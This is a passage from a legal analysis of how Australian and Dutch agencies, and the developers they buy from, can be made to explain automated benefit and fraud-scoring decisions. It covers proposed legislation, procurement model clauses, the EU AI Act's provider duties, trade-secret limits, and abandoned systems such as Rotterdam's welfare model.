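The accompanying legislation, which appears to have become law by September, goes further than the aged-care rules. According to iTnews, it allows computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", including exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The argument from *Pintarich* therefore fails for such decisions. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review.

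The duty to give reasons demands more when such a decision involves judgement. "You scored 40" might be enough when legislation assigns a class to the score, but it wouldn't explain why the system rated someone's support as reasonable or unreasonable. The NDIS may therefore give Australian courts a better opportunity than aged care to decide how much of a model's reasoning an agency must disclose.

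### A general law on automated decisions

Kate Chaney's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 would put the Robodebt recommendations into law. It would regulate automation that other statutes authorise, without granting any new power to automate. According to OPAX, whose summary of the bill is machine-written, its main provisions are:

- **Explanation.** Agencies must notify people affected by an automated decision and give them a meaningful explanation.
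- **Override.** A human must be able to override high-risk automation, and existing routes to review remain open.
- **Register.** A public register must list the systems.
- **Audit.** The Commonwealth Ombudsman can review and audit them.

Agencies would also have to assess the risks before automating, and generally could not automate discretionary judgements. The bill allows exceptions to that ban, so its effect on the NDIS would depend on how those exceptions fit with the new disability legislation.

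The explanation duty would help Ms K because she wouldn't have to find a statute that gives her a right to reasons. How courts read "meaningful" would determine whether the duty covered the extra 0.30 in her score. An Australian court might follow the European reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it wouldn't have to.

For her mother, the override would matter more than the explanation, because she already knows the class is too low. The audit power would do the most to test the model itself. *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (Chaney, 2026) also calls for the government to test internally whether its tools get decisions right, which would catch some errors before anyone complained.

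Kate Chaney MP criticises the government's aged-care change as too narrow because it does nothing to prevent the same problem in the NDIS or Centrelink (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). That seems right, but a general law would still need exceptions for simple calculations. An official shouldn't have to reconsider every payment that software works out from a formula in a statute.

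### The government's own plans

In July 2026 the government tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, one of several AI safety priorities announced that month (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). The government committed to fair, accurate and transparent decisions but didn't specify any duties. The framework could eventually match Chaney's bill or amount to little more than guidance, and Ms K has nothing in it to rely on until there is a draft.

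A modest new duty begins on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must start disclosing certain uses of automated decision-making. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the policy must list the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved, and distinguish decisions the program makes alone from those it contributes to.

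The duty covers rule-based and learned systems, and it can apply even if an official makes the final decision. It may not cover a model that only selects people for checks, since agencies could argue that selection isn't directly related to the later decision.

Ms K's agency could probably comply by writing, "We use information about your income and address in a program that decides benefit claims." She would learn that a program had decided her claim and could then ask for reasons, but she wouldn't learn that moving house had counted against her. To write that sentence, the agency would need to contact the developer only if it didn't know which data the model used.

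A second round of privacy reform could bring Australia closer to the European position. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the government has indicated support for a right to request meaningful information about how significant automated decisions are made. In July 2026 the government was still planning to consult on that round. If Parliament enacted the right, Ms K could ask how her income and house move had produced 0.70 without first bringing a case about the refusal.

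## How an agency's duty reaches the developer

An agency stays responsible for work it outsources, but if a court orders Ms K's agency to explain her score, the order doesn't bind the company that built the model. The company has to help only if a contract or a statute aimed at developers requires it to. Otherwise it will help only if refusing would cost it sales. Companies like Dun & Bradstreet, which owe people an explanation themselves, are an exception.

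### Amsterdam's model clauses

In 2018, the City of Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithms. It also published a version for other municipalities, *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (model clauses for the responsible use of algorithmic applications). *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (Prinsen and Naves, 2023) says that the city has to be open with its citizens and that transparency from suppliers is "vital" for this.

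The clauses apply to software that helps a municipality make or prepare decisions, and to software for enforcement or fraud investigations. They would therefore cover a model that only selected Ms K for a check, although the duty to give reasons often does not. The supplier must provide three kinds of information on request.

| Information | What it includes | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural transparency | Choices, assumptions, categories of data, known risks | Anyone, because the municipality may publish it |
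| Technical transparency | Source code, data used in development, the model's parameters, its performance | The municipality or its auditor, for an audit |
| Explainability | The main factors behind an individual outcome, and the changes to the input that would have altered it | Anyone, because the municipality may publish it |

The first row closely matches what the Raad van State demanded in AERIUS I. The last row comes closest to the duty to give reasons, because it also includes any technical information the municipality needs to defend a decision in an objection or appeal, and any the other side needs to test that decision. If Ms K's agency had bought its model on these terms, it could ask the supplier how her two facts had combined and put the answer in its letter.

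The supplier can't avoid this by calling the fitted numbers technical information, which the municipality must keep confidential if it is a business secret. If information falls under more than one heading, the municipality may apply whichever rule suits it best. The supplier may, however, give its source code to an independent auditor instead of the municipality if it pays any extra cost.

While the contract runs, the supplier must deliver the explanation and normally can't charge for it. After it ends, the supplier only has to make an effort to provide one, and the municipality must pay a reasonable fee. This is a weakness, since an appeal can easily outlast a software contract.

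Under Amsterdam's terms, the municipality may audit the supplier once a year and set a reasonable deadline for repairing defects. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default, which under Dutch law generally allows the municipality to claim damages and end the contract. Read literally, though, the repair rule covers only breaches of the article on audits. Gemeente Bergen op Zoom's adaptation, *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2025), extends the rule to any breach of the contract. It also requires the supplier to report new variables, data sources or techniques, so the municipality would know if the model had changed.

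Neither version gives the person affected any rights against the supplier. Ms K would depend on the agency to use its own rights on her behalf. The clauses also don't specify how to check that an explanation is faithful. A supplier could send a chart of SHAP values, calculated against a baseline it chose, and say that it had identified the main factors. The agency would do better with a contract that requires the supplier to change the inputs and rerun the model that made the decision.

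Dutch buyers do use these terms. Amsterdam's clauses and an earlier draft, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI voor het rechtvaardig gebruik*, appear in tender files on TenderNed, the government's procurement platform. Bergen op Zoom's version is also in a tender file. The association of Dutch municipalities, the Vereniging van Nederlandse Gemeenten (2026), mentions Amsterdam's purchasing terms as one way to gain control over AI. But tender files show only what buyers asked for, and there seems to be no public example of a municipality using the clauses to get an explanation of one person's result.

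### The European and Australian clauses

Amsterdam's terms became the basis for the Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023), which any public organisation can use to buy AI from an outside supplier. The clauses are not an official EU document. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to help explain individual outcomes to the people affected, again by identifying the key factors and the changes that would have led to a different result. The buyer may give those people this information and use it in court. The clauses are meant to be attached to a larger contract that covers matters such as liability, so the consequences of a breach vary from buyer to buyer.

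An updated version appeared in March 2025. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, predicts that buyers who hoped for "plug and play" guidance will be disappointed, because the annexes still need properly developed options. O'Connell, in *Beyond the Buzzwords*, notes that procurement officers must turn the requirements into concrete terms themselves. For Ms K's model, a purchasing official would have had to foresee, perhaps years before she applied, that claimants might need to know about combined effects.

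The Australian government published its own model clauses in March 2025. They aren't a complete contract, and the buyer has to specify how the seller will meet explainability standards, according to a note by the government's lawyers (AGS, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses*, 2025). The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on buying technology, provides a full contract in its *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*.

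The template has one set of clauses for systems that the seller builds or adapts for the agency and another for ready-made products. Under the first set, the agency is entitled to all the information it needs to understand the logic behind an individual output and which features contributed to it. The agency may disclose this information to the people affected, in legal proceedings or for any other purpose of its own. It can also add specific items to the entitlement, such as the weightings, the source code, and the changes to the inputs that would produce a different output. For ready-made products, the duty to explain an individual output is optional, and the agency gets no matching right to pass the explanation on. What Ms K can learn may therefore depend on which set of clauses an official chose.

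Both sets require explanations only "in accordance with best industry practice". If nobody in the industry can explain a certain kind of model well, a supplier could argue that it meets this standard by providing very little. Amsterdam's duty to deliver a result is stricter. A supplier that can't explain its model would be in breach at the first request, so it has a good reason not to bid.

The template also requires sellers to follow the Australian Government's AI technical standard, which defines explainability as the ability "to express important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way people can understand. A seller might think listing Ms K's two facts was enough, so an agency that wants their combined effect explained should expressly ask for that.

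If the seller may have breached the contract, the agency can demand a plan within five days for fixing the problem and its causes, and it keeps its other remedies, including termination. The system must also log its outputs, which helps to establish what score it gave and when. But explaining a score may require the version of the model that produced it. The clause that makes a seller keep earlier versions is optional and appears only in the set of clauses for systems built or adapted for the agency. If the seller has overwritten the version that gave Ms K a score of 0.70, it can tell her only what the new version would do.

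Agencies don't have to use any of this. Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) describe the March 2025 clauses as quite friendly to buyers in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, and expect sellers to ask for changes. They object, fairly, that the clauses hardly address the buyer's part in training a system and choosing its data. If Ms K's agency supplied the old claims, the vendor may not know how investigators picked them.

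### Trade secrets and information requests

A supplier's promise to explain is less useful if the agency has promised to keep the explanation secret. Under the Australian template, the agency may not disclose what the contract lists as the supplier's confidential information, except where the law authorises or requires it or for public accountability. An agency that let a supplier list "all model parameters" would need one of these exceptions to disclose them, and might instead leave them out of its reasons under section 13A of the ADJR Act. The agency could avoid this problem by keeping explanations of individual outputs off the list.

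People can also seek access to a model under freedom of information law, even if they have no decision to challenge. But an Australian agency can refuse to release a trade secret without weighing the public interest in disclosure. In *Cordover and Australian Electoral Commission* (2015), the Administrative Appeals Tribunal upheld the Commission's refusal to release the source code of its software for counting Senate votes. The software was rule-based and followed the steps in electoral law. The Commission also used it to run elections for paying clients, which gave the code commercial value. If the code that counts votes in a national election can be a trade secret, a vendor's scoring model probably has a good chance of being one too.

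An agency also can't release documents it doesn't have. An optional clause in the template lets it demand documents from the seller if someone has requested them and they relate to the performance of the contract. The trade-secret exemption still applies once the agency has them, so the clause mainly stops a seller from withholding ordinary records.

Under the Dutch Open Government Act, an authority must also refuse to release business and manufacturing data that a company gave it in confidence, again without weighing the public interest. For other commercially sensitive information, it must weigh the company's interest against the public interest in disclosure. Amsterdam's clauses largely avoid these limits, because a supplier that has agreed to let the municipality publish its explanations can hardly claim that it gave them in confidence.

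This exemption also matters on appeal, because an authority may ask to keep a real trade secret out of the case documents it shows the claimant. If the court agrees, only the judge can read those documents, and the court normally needs the claimant's consent to base its ruling on them. Ms K would have to choose between letting the court use evidence she can't see or respond to and having it rule without that evidence.

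The most relevant Dutch ruling on trade secrets involved a private company. In an April 2023 judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold an explanation of automated decisions about drivers. The drivers relied on the GDPR, which gives rights only to the people whose data a company uses. A journalist who requested the same information from a public authority would have to rely on the Open Government Act, which protects secrets more strongly.

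### The AI Act's duties on developers

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will impose duties directly on the developers of high-risk systems such as Ms K's model. The Act calls these developers "providers" to distinguish them from the "deployers" that use the systems. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and need for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

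Interpreting an output is easier than explaining it. The instructions for Ms K's model might state that 40 of every 100 claims with a score of at least 0.60 turned out to be overstated. An official who read this would know not to treat 0.70 as proof, but still wouldn't know why Ms K had scored 0.70. The provider could argue that article 13 requires nothing more, and that "where applicable" lets it admit that the system can't produce explanations of its outputs. The agency could reply that it can't use a score appropriately without knowing whether the score reflects something irrelevant. The agency's reading fits better with article 86, under which it must explain the system's role to Ms K, but the wording allows both readings.

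Regulators enforce article 13, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Ms K can complain to a regulator, but article 13 doesn't entitle her to an explanation from the provider.

An agency is itself the provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. This includes systems built by an in-house team and can include bespoke models commissioned from a vendor. Under article 25, a provider and a company that supplies it with a system, tool or component must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. An agency that is the provider would therefore no longer need to persuade the vendor to agree to help, though they could still disagree about the details. Article 25 also leaves trade secrets protected.

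Article 25 also covers repurposed systems. If an agency used a general-purpose chatbot to assess benefit claims, the agency would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A company that doesn't want to explain outputs to benefit claimants can therefore avoid this duty by ruling out such a change in its terms of use. The agency would then be responsible for a system it couldn't explain, and would be better off not using it.

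Agencies can put the same duties in a contract now, without waiting until December 2027. The SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) include terms on technical documentation, record keeping and information for deployers. A contract may be the only quick solution for older systems, because the Act as adopted in 2024 did not require systems already in use by public authorities to comply until August 2030, unless their design changed significantly before then.

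Australia has no equivalent. Hall & Wilcox's *AI procurement in Australia* advises buyers to manage many of the risks through contracts, because the country has mostly relied on existing laws and guidance instead of a comprehensive AI statute. A Digital Transformation Agency (2025) policy, in force since 15 December 2025, requires agencies to complete impact assessments for their AI use cases, name an accountable officer for each use and record it in an internal register. An assessment could stop an agency from buying a model it can't explain, but the policy doesn't apply to vendors. Separate government guidance, *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026), tells buyers to look for a practical explanation instead of "trust us" responses, but a supplier needs to provide one only if it wants the sale.

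### Who can refuse the agency's terms

An agency can demand more from a developer that needs its business. Some developers also can't explain an individual output.

| Developer | Can it refuse the agency's terms? | Could it explain an individual output? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own team | No, since managers can instruct it | Usually, if the model is readable and the team kept its records |
| A specialist vendor | Yes, but government may be most of its market | Yes for a readable model, only partly for an opaque one |
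| A supplier of a general-purpose language model | Yes, at little cost to itself | Not reliably, though it can provide records and access for testing |

An in-house team's main weakness is likely to be poor record-keeping. The Dutch tax authority controlled its own selection tools but often couldn't document the basis for their criteria. Dutch archive law helps a little. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that it requires an authority to keep information about the algorithms it uses in an orderly and accessible state.

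A vendor that specialises in fraud models for benefit agencies has few other customers, so several agencies that insist on the same terms can probably get them. A small municipality acting alone has less bargaining power, especially if it lacks the expertise to judge the vendor's answer. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. An agency can realistically ask what Ms K would have scored without the house move, provided the vendor can rerun the model, but a complete account of a large neural network is an unrealistic demand.

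The agency can bargain best before it signs the contract. Once its staff and other software depend on the model, the vendor can charge for every extra explanation or refuse to provide any. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix 3*, part of its guidance on trying out AI, recommends that contracts require vendors to hand over model artefacts (the files that make up a fitted model) and documentation. This is meant to let agencies change suppliers, but an agency could also use the files to rerun Ms K's claim even if the vendor had gone out of business.

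A company that sells a general-purpose language model to millions of customers can easily do without one benefits agency. Under Australia's template, terms that users accept by clicking "I agree" have no effect, but agencies don't have to use the template. Since February 2026, agencies buying through the federal software and cloud panel have been able to choose between the standard contract, a government licence and a licence written by the seller (Pollock, 2026, *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance*).

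A government can get more from a supplier by negotiating for all its agencies at once. Australia buys from Microsoft under a single agreement for all federal agencies, and GovTech Review's *DTA signs single sourcing agreement with Microsoft* quotes an official who credits such agreements with stronger protections, better terms and lower costs. A government could use the same approach to get terms on how developers explain their systems.

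Even a cooperative supplier of a language model can't reliably trace a recommendation back to a fact in Ms K's file. The supplier could more usefully agree to keep available the version of the model that produced the recommendation, save any written reasoning, and let the agency run altered files through the model many times. These are ordinary commercial services, so a contract can define them precisely and a court can tell whether the supplier provided them.

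The company that signs the government's contract has often built its claims tool on another company's language model. The Australian template makes this seller fully responsible for what it supplies, whichever model it uses, so the seller may promise explanations that it can't produce without the developer's help. If the developer refuses, the agency can hold the seller liable for breach of contract, but Ms K still won't have an explanation. The agency should therefore check before signing that the seller has secured the same access from the developer.

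Sanchez-Graells argues more generally that public procurement can't effectively act as a "regulatory gatekeeper" for government AI. The argument seems right where the supplier is much stronger than the buyer, or where the buyer doesn't know what to ask. It is less convincing for a specialist vendor with a few government customers, because those customers can buy from a competitor whose model they can explain.

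### Systems that governments gave up

The clearest example of a government giving up a model because nobody could check it comes from the United States, where the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and was a learned system in that its numbers came from fitting it to data. SAS treated the method as a trade secret, and even the district couldn't verify the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district then agreed in a settlement not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

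The order in that case didn't need to bind SAS. The district had a constitutional duty to treat its teachers fairly and couldn't meet it with a secret model, so the model lost its value to the district. The judge didn't require the district to reveal the trade secret. A supplier may keep its secret, but a public body may then be unable to use the product for decisions about people.

Dutch examples are less clear-cut. SyRI ended because a court found it too opaque and too hard to verify, but it may not have been a learned system. From 2017, Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients for fraud checks with a learned model that the consultancy Accenture had first developed. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 facts about each person, so no official could have followed it by hand. Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021 after outside criticism, which concerned the risk of discrimination at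 least as much as the lack of transparency. The city later gave the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, who tested it and found that characteristics such as being a woman or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

Concern about explanation influenced the design of Amsterdam's Smart Check project, which selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. It tested the model for bias, adjusted it and ran a pilot in 2023. Although the model was readable, the city then abandoned the project because the pilot revealed new biases and no clear advantage over caseworkers.

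Systems that agencies never bought are much harder to find. An agency has little reason to announce that it rejected a product, and a company that can't meet the terms of a tender may not bid. A municipality that includes Amsterdam's clauses in its tender documents may therefore never know which suppliers the clauses deterred.
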